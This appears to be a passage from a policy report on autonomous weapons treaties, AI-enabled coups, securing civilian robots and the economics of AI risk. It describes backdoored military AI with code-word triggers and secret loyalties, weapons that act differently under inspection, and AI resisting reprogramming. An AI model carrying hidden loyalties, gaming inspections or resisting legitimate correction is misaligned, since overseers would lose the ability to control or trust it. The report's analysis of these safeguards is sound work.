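| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
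| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia or the United States could block a binding version then as well. The treaty's supporters accepted the result because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

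The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one. They could write a treaty without the objectors, as states did for landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would discourage some suppliers and allies, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. Its own members might also leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

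### What each side wants

| State or body | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms, with each state applying the existing laws of war |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and humanitarian concerns must be balanced against defence |
| China | On-and-off support for some kind of ban |
| ICRC | A ban on two kinds of autonomous weapon and limits on the rest |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding protocol, negotiated within a year |
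| France | One document with binding and non-binding parts |

EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

China's support for a ban commits it to very little. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" weapons, and the features it listed included having no way to stop the weapon once it has started. Few commanders would want such a weapon. China also declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, as did the United States, Russia and Israel. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it. Trump and Xi's promise in Shenzhen to involve people in major military decisions does not rule out letting a machine choose individual targets.

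The ICRC wants to ban only two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. Its proposed text covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The landmine treaty uses almost the same words, because a landmine is in effect a very simple autonomous weapon.

The ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon that targets people would often have to recognise when a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and that it may fail to do so. The ICRC would let other autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon, and a weapon may not detect the change. The ICRC (2026) would also limit how long these weapons operate, over what area and on what scale.

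Better technology could weaken the practical part of this case. If machines could identify surrendering soldiers more reliably than frightened young men can, a ban might lead to more deaths. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the ethical objection would remain, because an algorithm should not determine who lives and who dies. Hinds also points out that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

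Russia replied that the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Most governments at the conference answered that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting in mind. The laws require a commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians but do not specify how much of that judgement a commander may leave to software.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

A software change alone can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one within a day. The drone needs a camera, a processor and motors either way.

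Human control is also a matter of degree. An operator who approves 600 targets an hour has six seconds on average to review each one, even though every strike will be recorded as approved by a person.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check individual attacks. Each weapon would record what its operator saw and ordered. The state would keep the recording secret but give an international body a short coded fingerprint of it. If another state later questioned an attack, inspectors could ask for the recording and compare it with the fingerprint. Any change to the recording would change its fingerprint, so the state could not alter the recording without being detected.

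Inspectors could also check a random sample of strike recordings. If a state makes 10,000 strikes a month and 2 percent have no human order behind them, inspectors who open 100 recordings have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one such strike. But a state could leave illegal strikes out of the record, or have an operator press a button for targets the machine had already chosen.

| Technique | What it can show | What it cannot show |
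|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the hardware | Whether a drone has a link to an operator, and how powerful its processor is | What software it will run in a war |
| Checking the installed software | Whether the drone carries an approved program at that moment | Whether someone will replace the program later |
| Testing the drone with its link cut | Whether it attacks without an operator during the test | Whether it behaves the same way elsewhere |
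| Monitoring radio traffic | Whether drones are exchanging video and commands with operators | Whether a silent drone is autonomous, on a cable or flying to fixed coordinates |
| Opening sealed records | Whether an operator gave an order before a recorded strike | Whether the operator exercised any judgement, or whether other strikes went unrecorded |
| Examining wreckage | What a captured drone was able to do | Whether the autonomous mode was switched on |

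Tests are vulnerable to cheating. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A weapon could likewise wait for an operator's approval only when it detected an inspection. Reading the software would help to rule this out, but a rival that can read a weapon's targeting software can also learn how to fool the weapon.

A country with a million remotely piloted drones might break out of an agreement limiting autonomous weapons within hours by making the drones autonomous, if it had already written and tested the software. Its rivals would therefore want similar software ready, and fear of retaliation would do more than inspectors to keep either side from using it.

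Governments could instead limit the number of armed drones, which inspectors can count regardless of the software they carry. But armies would have to give up a weapon they now rely on, and small drones are easy to hide. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that criminals and other private groups can buy or even build autonomous weapons. An agreement between governments would not stop those groups, but it might reduce how many military-grade weapons reach them.

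### When robots outnumber people

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman said he could see the case for human control of weapons today, while people still do most of the work in armies. But he imagined a later world with thousands or even millions of robots for each person. In that world, he argued, an army without AI would be so weak that a ban on military AI would be close to disarmament and a ban on war.

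Shulman hopes the world disarms, but as with a ban on nuclear weapons, the arrangement would have to stop anyone who tried to break it. Suppose a country has 10 million people and 1,000 robots for each of them. If it secretly armed one robot in every 1,000, it would have 10 million fighting machines, one for each person. Neighbours with only human soldiers could not resist them.

Whoever enforced the ban would therefore have to detect the conversion very early or have automated forces too. If the enforcer had them, an automated army would still exist, and every country's safety would depend on who controlled it.

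### One commander

A coup requires many people to cooperate, or at least stand aside. Shulman argues that democracies survive partly because election losers expect fair treatment and another chance to win. They also survive because soldiers may refuse to overthrow the government, and AI could replace those soldiers.

Officers can stop a plot by refusing to take part, even if each one is likely to go along. If a plotter needs 100 officers, and each is 95 percent likely to go along, the chance that all of them do is 0.6 percent. A plotter who commands perfectly obedient machines needs none of them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, called a military whose equipment all follows the same general "extremely unstable". A treaty that required human control of every weapon would not remove this danger, because a human general could still command all the machines.

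Rulers who distrust their armies may find obedient machines attractive. Xi Jinping's corruption crackdown has removed more than half of China's top officers since 2022. The Georgetown researchers suggest that the leadership wants military AI partly because it distrusts those who remain.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could openly make military AI loyal to one person. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into systems the army later deploys, and those systems could pass it on to the AI they help to build. A few people with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup and develop weapons before anyone else could respond. Plotters would not need to control a fully automated army, because small forces have carried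 out coups when the rest of the army did not intervene.

Automated police raise the same problem, because a government that wanted to suppress a protest would no longer need officers willing to fire on the crowd. The ICRC warns that police and other security forces could use autonomous weapons built to target people, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

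Human soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. Shulman wants to give military and police AI the same duty in four steps:

1. Rival political factions jointly examine the principles that the AI would follow and test how it applies them in a constitutional crisis.
2. A large supermajority approves the principles, and any later change to them.
3. The AI refuses illegal orders and also resists illegal attempts to reprogram it, since otherwise a plotter could simply remove the refusal.
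4. Judges review suspected violations quickly enough to matter.

Shulman models the joint audit on the American Federal Election Commission, which includes both parties because neither would trust an overseer from the other. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that AI follow the law and that independent experts check it for hidden loyalties. They want several parties to share control of the most capable systems so that no small group can use them alone.

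### Proving that a system is loyal

Auditors must then establish that a system follows the approved principles, and their methods are still imperfect. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular signal and then obey someone else. If the signal is one of a trillion equally likely inputs, a billion tests have only a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. Shulman warns that a contractor could in principle use a code word to take over the army that had bought its AI.

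Auditors who have access to the code, training data and development records can look for evidence of tampering in more places. They could still miss it, because programmers have hidden flaws even in software that anyone could read. Auditors might also train the model further to disrupt any hidden trigger, or use a weaker AI they trust to cross-examine a stronger one.

Another safeguard is to require a majority of several AI systems to approve any use of force. Suppose there are three, and each has a 10 percent chance of a hidden loyalty. If the chances are independent, there is a 2.8 percent chance that at least two are compromised. If all three come from the same original model, they may share the flaw, and the risk stays close to 10 percent. The systems would therefore need to come from independent developers using separate tools and data.

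Joint audits are easier within a country than between rivals. Two parties in the same parliament can inspect their own army's AI, and both want it to work against foreign enemies. If the United States and China let each other inspect their military AI, each would reveal weaknesses in its defences. Shulman also wants AI that serves an international agreement to be secure against capture by any member, but auditors from every member would have to agree that it is secure.

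### Objections to machines that may refuse

Commanders need to know that their weapons will work. Suppose one order in 10,000 is illegal, and a machine refuses 99 percent of illegal orders but also one in 1,000 legal ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would rightly refuse about one and wrongly refuse about ten. Commanders would soon want a way to overrule it, and a plotter could use the same override. Enemies could also make a legal attack look illegal, for example by putting civilian markings on military vehicles.

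These drawbacks are easier to accept for some orders than for others. An air-defence system that wrongly refuses to fire at an incoming missile may cause a disaster within seconds, while an order to surround the parliament can usually wait for a judge to review it. Designers could therefore let machines refuse orders against the country's own citizens and institutions much more readily than orders to defend against an attack from abroad.

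The law may also be unclear when it matters most. Shulman notes that Latin American presidents and congresses have often both claimed to be in the right while the courts were divided, leaving the army to pick a side. An automated army would face the same choice, but its designers would have made it in advance. Obeying the law would also not help if a ruler changed the law before giving the order. Requiring a supermajority to change the machines' principles reduces that risk but also makes honest mistakes in them harder to correct.

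The most serious objection is that a machine able to resist reprogramming might resist people who were entitled to reprogram it. An AI with faulty goals could judge a legitimate correction to be illegal, and a protection against coups would then cause humans to lose control of the AI. One way to reduce this danger is to put the protection outside the AI, in hardware that could accept new instructions only with coded approval from, say, the courts, the legislature and the military. The AI could then decline an order without having to fight anyone who tried to change it. It would still be only as trustworthy as the hardware controls, and the people who hold the approval codes could conspire.

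A country could also keep enough people in its army and police that no group could seize power with machines alone. This would preserve the old protection against coups without requiring anyone to prove that the machines are loyal. But the country would be weaker than a rival that automated fully, so governments would be more willing to do this if their rivals did the same.

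## General-purpose robots: proposals to limit and monitor them

A country could keep robots out of its army and still have millions of civilian ones that an enemy might take over. Proposals to prevent this would limit what robots can do, restrict who can give them instructions, and let inspectors check them.

### How many robots there are

Factories were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 that year, 59 percent of all new ones, and the United States installed about 38,500. Most industrial robots are arms bolted to the floor, so someone who hijacked one could injure a worker or ruin a production line but could not send the robot anywhere.

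Humanoids can move around, but there are far fewer of them. The research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 new ones in 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). It counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, and much of the growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) expected more than 50,000 for the whole year.

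Another firm, IDC, forecasts sales of more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Sales would have to roughly double every year to reach that from 50,000. About 1.5 million humanoids would then be in use by the end of 2030, if few had worn out.

Even now, nobody has a reliable count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists estimates from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. The estimates may be based on different definitions of a humanoid, and an inspection agreement would first have to settle on one.

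China dominates in all the estimates. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* reports Counterpoint figures showing that AgiBot made 43 percent of the humanoids shipped in that half-year, Unitree made 31 percent, and the five largest makers were all Chinese. TechNode gives China 78 percent of IDC's total, while Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, gives it 95 percent. These figures may differ because the lower one counts robots delivered in China and the higher one counts robots from Chinese companies.

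### The threat from ordinary robots

In a 2025 RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues warn that a hostile state, or an AI beyond human control, could turn robots in ordinary use against people. They compare a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee, because it is already inside the home, office or port that the attacker wants to reach. Their analysis also covers self-driving vehicles and drones.

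A criminal might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone with little risk of being identified. A state could attack on a much larger scale. In the paper's main example, robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Self-driving vehicles block the roads so that emergency services can't get through, and locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs are slow if robots have replaced many of the people who knew how to make them.

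Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how likely such an attack is. Humanoids are still too few to play a large part in one, so for now an attacker would have to rely mainly on vehicles and drones. The paper argues for acting early because designs and standards are easier to change before millions of robots are in use.

Its framework is a pyramid. Safe design is at the base, security comes next, and law is at the top.

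### Safe design

A safe robot can work around people, and if something breaks, it moves out of the way and waits. People supervise the dangerous steps of hazardous jobs. Designers can also limit a robot's speed, range of motion and force. Halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, but the robot then takes twice as long to cross the house. Limiting a care robot's force enough to keep it from hurting a patient may also leave it unable to lift one.

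Limits on a robot's speed and strength prevent accidents better than they prevent sabotage, because even a slow, weak robot can turn on a gas tap. A hijacker could also remove a limit that exists only in software. A smaller motor gives more protection, since no software update can make it stronger.

Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving a robot only the features its job requires. A robot that never handles objects doesn't need hands, and one with a simple job doesn't need a powerful processor. A robot that cannot run a large AI model is also less useful to a hijacker. However, these limits make a robot less versatile, and versatility is the main reason to buy a humanoid.

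### Controlling who gives the instructions

The paper's most restrictive proposal is to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the software that controls mobile robots. A robot would use narrow AI to move around and do its assigned tasks, though developers could still use a general model to create that narrow AI. Owners could no longer give the robot tasks its designers had not foreseen.

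A second ban would stop AGI from writing or installing control software unless a person authorised and supervised the work. This would make development slower and more expensive, and would achieve little if the person approved code without understanding it.

Robots would receive software updates only while plugged in at authorised charging stations. If they accepted updates by radio instead, and each infected robot infected one more every hour, a single infected robot would grow to about a million in 20 hours. Wired updates would block that route, but a robot that charges once a day would wait 12 hours on average for an urgent software fix.

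Wired updates also do not help if the attacker controls the manufacturer's update system. Someone who took over AgiBot's and Unitree's systems could reach about three quarters of the humanoids sold in the first half of 2026. Manufacturers could send each update to a small number of robots first and watch for problems, but malicious code could stay inactive until the update had reached the rest.

Another rule would block all radio signals except those from authorised sources. To use a large AI model, a robot needs either a powerful processor of its own or a radio link to a data centre. Combining this rule with a limit on processing power would therefore be a severe restriction, leaving robots with only narrow AI.

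Four other measures need radio links of their own:

- An encrypted channel lets authorised people steer a robot away from danger. Someone has to pay for staff to be on call, and they may need to see through the robot's cameras.
- Geofences are boundaries that a robot must not cross. Transmitters near a refinery, for example, could warn drones to stay away. Owners would have to accept longer routes and places where their robots could not work.
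- A remote shutdown signal stops a robot or sends it somewhere safe. The owner loses the robot's help until someone restarts it, even if the alarm was false.
- A status beacon broadcasts where a robot is and whether it is working normally. This helps people and other machines nearby, but it also makes the robot easy to track.

Each receiver gives an attacker another possible way in. If the robot's main computer controls the beacon, the beacon's signal is also weak evidence that the robot is safe, because a hijacker could make the beacon keep reporting that all is well. A separate sealed chip would be harder to deceive, but would add to the robot's price.

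### What the law could forbid

At the top of the pyramid, governments could make manufacturers liable for harm, set compulsory standards and restrict how people use robots. Vermeer and colleagues would ban weaponised, generally capable robots with AGI from all civilian settings. They would also consider banning robots that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials without human involvement.

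In the paper, the most worrying robots are those that combine high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run AGI. Any one of these abilities is much less dangerous alone. For example, neither a powerful computer nor a dexterous arm fixed to a workbench could carry explosives to a refinery. But the same combination would let a robot do most household and factory work, so the paper suggests banning it only in some sensitive places and regulating it carefully elsewhere.

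A ban would also be hard to enforce. A manufacturer might stay just below a legal limit on computing power, or sell a robot without hands and let someone else supply them. With millions of robots in use, inspectors could not examine them all.

### A vacuum cleaner and a humanoid

The same rule can be almost free for one robot and very costly for another:

| Measure | Robot vacuum | Household humanoid |
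|---|---|---|
| No AGI in the controller | Little loss, since cleaning floors needs only narrow AI | Cannot carry out many unexpected requests |
| Updates only by wire | Easy, because it returns to a charging dock anyway | Easy at home, but slower repairs if it works elsewhere |
| Restricted radio | The owner may lose control by phone | May lose access to a larger AI model or a remote helper |
| Limits on speed and force | Little loss | Slower work and less help with lifting |
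| Geofence | The walls of the home are usually enough | Needed outdoors, and may rule out some errands |
| Status beacon | Little benefit inside the home | Useful in the street, intrusive at home |
| Remote shutdown | Can usually stop where it is | May fall over or drop something |

Vermeer and colleagues would allow robot vacuums in most homes and offices with few rules, but ban them from places such as the Oval Office and military command centres, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour saved. A humanoid would need much stricter rules even in an ordinary home. A hijacked vacuum could record a conversation or trip someone on the stairs, while a hijacked humanoid could also unlock the door or pick up a knife.

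As a compromise, a humanoid robot could use a general model for planning while a separate narrow system controlled its motors and blocked dangerous movements. The robot could then respond to an unfamiliar request without giving the general model full control of its body. The narrow system would still have to distinguish a dangerous use of a kitchen knife from an ordinary one.

### How many robots to inspect

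Inspectors could use random checks to find out whether anyone has altered a fleet. Suppose two countries agree not to prepare their civilian robots for war, and each gives the other a register of its robots. If a share *p* of the robots has been altered and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance that they miss every altered robot is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they need

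*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

If 1 percent of the fleet has been altered, 299 checks are enough. At 0.1 percent, inspectors need about 2,995.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. Carl Shulman imagines a world with thousands of robots per person. Even if a country in that world had billions of robots, about 3,000 checks would probably expose it if it had armed one in every 1,000 of its registered robots.

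But a fixed number of altered robots gets harder to find as the fleet grows. If 1,000 altered robots were enough for an attack, inspectors would need these samples:

| Robots in the fleet | Share altered | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 100 million | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

A team checking ten robots a day would need 300 working days to finish the second sample, and the last sample would take 120 such teams a year.

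Inspectors would also make mistakes in practice. If a check detects an altered robot only half the time, they would need about twice as many checks. They may also raise false alarms when an owner has modified a robot or an update has failed. If inspectors wrongly flagged one normal robot in 1,000, a sample of 2,995 from a fleet with 0.1 percent altered would produce about three real alarms and three false ones. The two governments would need a way to investigate alarms without treating each one as a breach.

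### What random checks cannot find

A random sample can include only robots on the register. If a country registers a million normal robots and hides 10,000 altered ones in a warehouse, inspectors could check every registered robot and find nothing wrong.

Inspectors could compare the register with the output of robot factories and the sales of important parts, such as motors and joints. They could also give every robot a serial number and treat any unregistered robot as evidence of cheating, as New START did with missiles outside their declared locations. But a 1 percent error in the records of a million robots would leave 10,000 unaccounted for. Robots are also much easier to take apart, resell and rebuild than long-range missiles.

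Someone could also change a robot's software after inspectors had checked it. A country that altered 1 percent of its fleet overnight would be ready to attack the next morning, but inspectors making 100 random checks a day would need three days for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered robot. If the country altered the whole fleet, the first check could reveal it, but perhaps only after the attack had begun. Random checks are therefore much better at finding alterations made well in advance than at warning of a sudden breakout.

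To gain time, governments could require manufacturers to publish a digital fingerprint of each update several days before robots installed it. A sealed chip in each robot would block any program whose fingerprint was not on the public list. Inspectors could then examine a few updates instead of thousands of machines. But urgent software fixes would take longer, and a government that had the robots in its possession might be able to bypass the chips.

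Vermeer and colleagues warn that malicious instructions alone might be enough to compromise the AI in future robots, without any change to its software. The program's fingerprint would then be the same before and after the attack. This is a strong reason to use narrow controllers, because a robot that can only process instructions about cleaning is much harder to redirect.

### Who controls the off switch

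A remote shutdown channel could stop an attack by hijacked robots, but an attacker who gained control of it could disable every robot that a hospital or power station relied on. A government could also use it to disable the robots of striking workers or a rebellious region. If most of a country's robots came from abroad, the manufacturer's government might be able to disable robots across the whole country.

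One safeguard is to divide control. Suppose a regulator, a court and the manufacturer each hold a key. Each key has a 5 percent chance per year of being stolen or misused, and each holder has a 90 percent chance of responding in time in an emergency. If these chances are independent, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Keys needed for a shutdown | Chance that enough keys for a shutdown are stolen or misused in a year | Chance of a timely shutdown in an emergency |
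|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three | 0.01% | 73% |

Requiring two of the three keys looks like the best compromise, but a government that controls the court and can give orders to the manufacturer effectively holds all three.

Another option is a shutdown signal that works only within, say, 50 metres. Police could use it to stop a dangerous robot in the street, and nobody could use it to disable a whole country's robots from one computer. But it would be of little use against a coordinated attack in hundreds of places.

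The shutdown must also work when an attacker controls the robot's main computer. A separate circuit that cuts power to the motors would do this, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and may fall on someone. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot give first priority to avoiding people, second to avoiding critical infrastructure, and third to reaching a safe place to await repair. A hijacked robot may not follow these priorities, so a backup circuit might have to lock its joints or lower it to the ground.

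### Privacy at home

A household humanoid needs cameras to do its work, so it may record children, visitors and medical care. A remote operator who takes control to prevent an accident may see all of this. A household could reduce the privacy risk by processing video inside the robot and requiring the owner's consent before anyone connects. But this processing requires more computing power, which also makes the robot more useful to a hijacker.

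A beacon with a permanent identification number could let strangers follow a robot and learn its owner's habits. The robot could instead change its public number every few minutes, and only an authorised body would be able to link the numbers. Switching off the beacon at home would protect privacy further, but neighbours would get no warning if the robot malfunctioned there.

A robot could give inspectors the fingerprint of its software while its video stayed encrypted, so inspections would not have to expose recordings. Inspectors would still have to visit private homes or ask owners to bring their robots to an inspection station. Owners with something to hide would be the least likely to come, so the sample would no longer be random.

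### The rules so far

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted imports of foreign-made advanced robots by adding them to its list of equipment that threatens national security, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The ban covers humanoids, four-legged robots and other mobile machines. It denies new models the FCC authorisation they need for import or sale, according to the law firm Fenwick. Another law firm, Steptoe, lists hacking and dependence on foreign supply chains among the government's reasons.

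Quartz (2026) reported that the ban does not apply to robots that people already own, models the FCC had already authorised, or federal purchases. The law firm Pillsbury notes that earlier listings named particular Chinese and Russian companies, whereas the new one covers every foreign manufacturer in the category unless it gets conditional approval. The ban reduces the risk that a foreign manufacturer will install a backdoor, but it does not make American robots harder to hack, and it leaves existing foreign robots in place. The federal exemption is also the reverse of RAND's approach, which is strictest at sensitive government sites.

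China will require a licence to export some legged robots, high-torque joints and related software from 29 December 2026, according to *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026). A legged robot needs a licence if it meets any one of several thresholds, such as weighing 80 kilograms with its battery, reaching 20 kilometres an hour or jumping 60 centimetres. The commerce ministry says these items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Xinhua, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*, 2026).

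Most humanoids fall outside the hardware rule because it excludes two-legged robots unless they can be joined into a controlled machine. But the software rules cover all legged robots, so a company exporting a humanoid's operating system or training tools may still need a licence. Clear thresholds are easy for customs officers to apply, but they encourage manufacturers to design robots that fall just outside them, such as one that weighs 79 kilograms. China partly guards against this by requiring exporters to list the specifications of robots that come close to a threshold.

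China has also issued robot guidelines that resemble parts of RAND's framework. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry a visible marker and must not pass themselves off as human. Developers should ensure people can take over a robot, or suspend or stop what it is doing. Robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities should not manipulate them emotionally or make them too dependent.

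In August 2026 China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including standards for testing and safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). China.com.cn's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026) reports that the Chinese industry is also exploring "identity cards" to track humanoids throughout their working lives. This could give inspectors the register they need, but it would also help the state track robots and their owners.

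The American import ban and the Chinese export controls limit trade to protect each country's own security. They are not mutual restraint, because neither government has promised to build fewer or less capable robots if the other does the same.

### Can one country act alone?

Protection against hijacking is worth having even if a rival does nothing. If it adds $1,000 to the price of a robot, protecting a country's million robots would cost $1 billion. If a mass hijacking would cause $100 billion of damage, and the protection cuts the annual chance of one from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the country avoids an expected $1.5 billion of damage a year.

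Individual buyers may choose a cheaper robot over a secure one, because most of the benefit of security goes to other people. They face something like a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and a government can solve it by requiring protection in every robot sold. If the rule also covers imports, domestic manufacturers are not at a disadvantage in the home market, although they may lose foreign customers to cheaper, less secure robots.

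Limits on capability are harder for one country to adopt alone. A country that kept general-purpose robots out of its factories could fall behind one that used them, and might then have to import the technology. Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that would not risk economic competitiveness. They recommend supporting American manufacturers as well as regulating robots, because depending on Chinese suppliers would worsen the security risks. A Chinese government worried about American AI could use the same argument to justify supporting its own manufacturers.

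American rules currently have little influence over most of the world's humanoids. *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) quotes the Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li, who said the import ban will protect American developers from price competition but "will not materially slow China's overall humanoid development". China has a large manufacturing base and can sell to other countries.

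Chinese standards could therefore do more for robot security worldwide than American ones, at least for now. If the Chinese government required secure updates and reliable shutdown, manufacturers would have reason to build them into their exports too, to avoid making two versions. Countries that bought the robots would still need to make sure that government could not use the shutdown channel.

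## The cost of restraint against the risk of racing

Limits on robots would deprive their owners of some useful work, and a pause in AI development could delay far larger benefits. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some people who could otherwise have lived would die during the pause. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for such benefits. Their answers run from about 2 percent to 97 percent, depending mainly on what they expect AI to bring and whose lives they count.

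### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines AI as a machine that society can run for as many years as it likes. Each year the machine runs, incomes grow by 10 percent, five times the usual American rate, but there is a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. When society switches the machine off, it keeps the income it has reached.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of spending. An average American spends about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Running the machine for another year raises income by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of death, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of spending. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and staying alive more. The ratio therefore rises from six, and society should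 stop running the machine when it reaches ten.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. The ratio then reaches ten only when incomes are 55 times today's, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with incomes up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years.

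If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the machine is worth running only while the ratio is below five. The ratio is already six, so society should never switch the machine on. Jones says both risk figures are made up, and with γ at 1, moving from the lower to the higher cuts the time society should run the machine from 40 years to zero.

In a second model, society either adopts AI and faces a single gamble on extinction, or never adopts it. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking:

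| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited income at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited income and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, so even unlimited income would raise it only a little. On Jones's scale, life today is worth 6 and the ceiling is 7. If incomes would otherwise stand still, it would be worth taking a risk of up to 14 percent to reach the ceiling. Ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

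Longer lives change the answer much more. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do as people get richer. In Jones's words, such gains are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. For anyone who thinks γ is 2 or more, the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on medicine and hardly at all on wealth.

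Jones leaves out the possibility that safety research makes AI less dangerous while society waits. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), adds pauses. With its code corrected in 2025, the extended model shows that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### What delay costs people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then gives them more years than never launching it if

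(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any *x* below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while safety research reduces the risk:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
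|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the delay, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence shortens it.

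The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5 percent of people die annually. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.7 percent of humanity a year, because most people are not yet old. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under his formulas is after eight months with a death rate of 2.5 percent, when the risk is 19 percent, but after more than 11 years with a death rate of 0.7 percent, when the risk is about 6 percent. The best wait is somewhat less than 11 years, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

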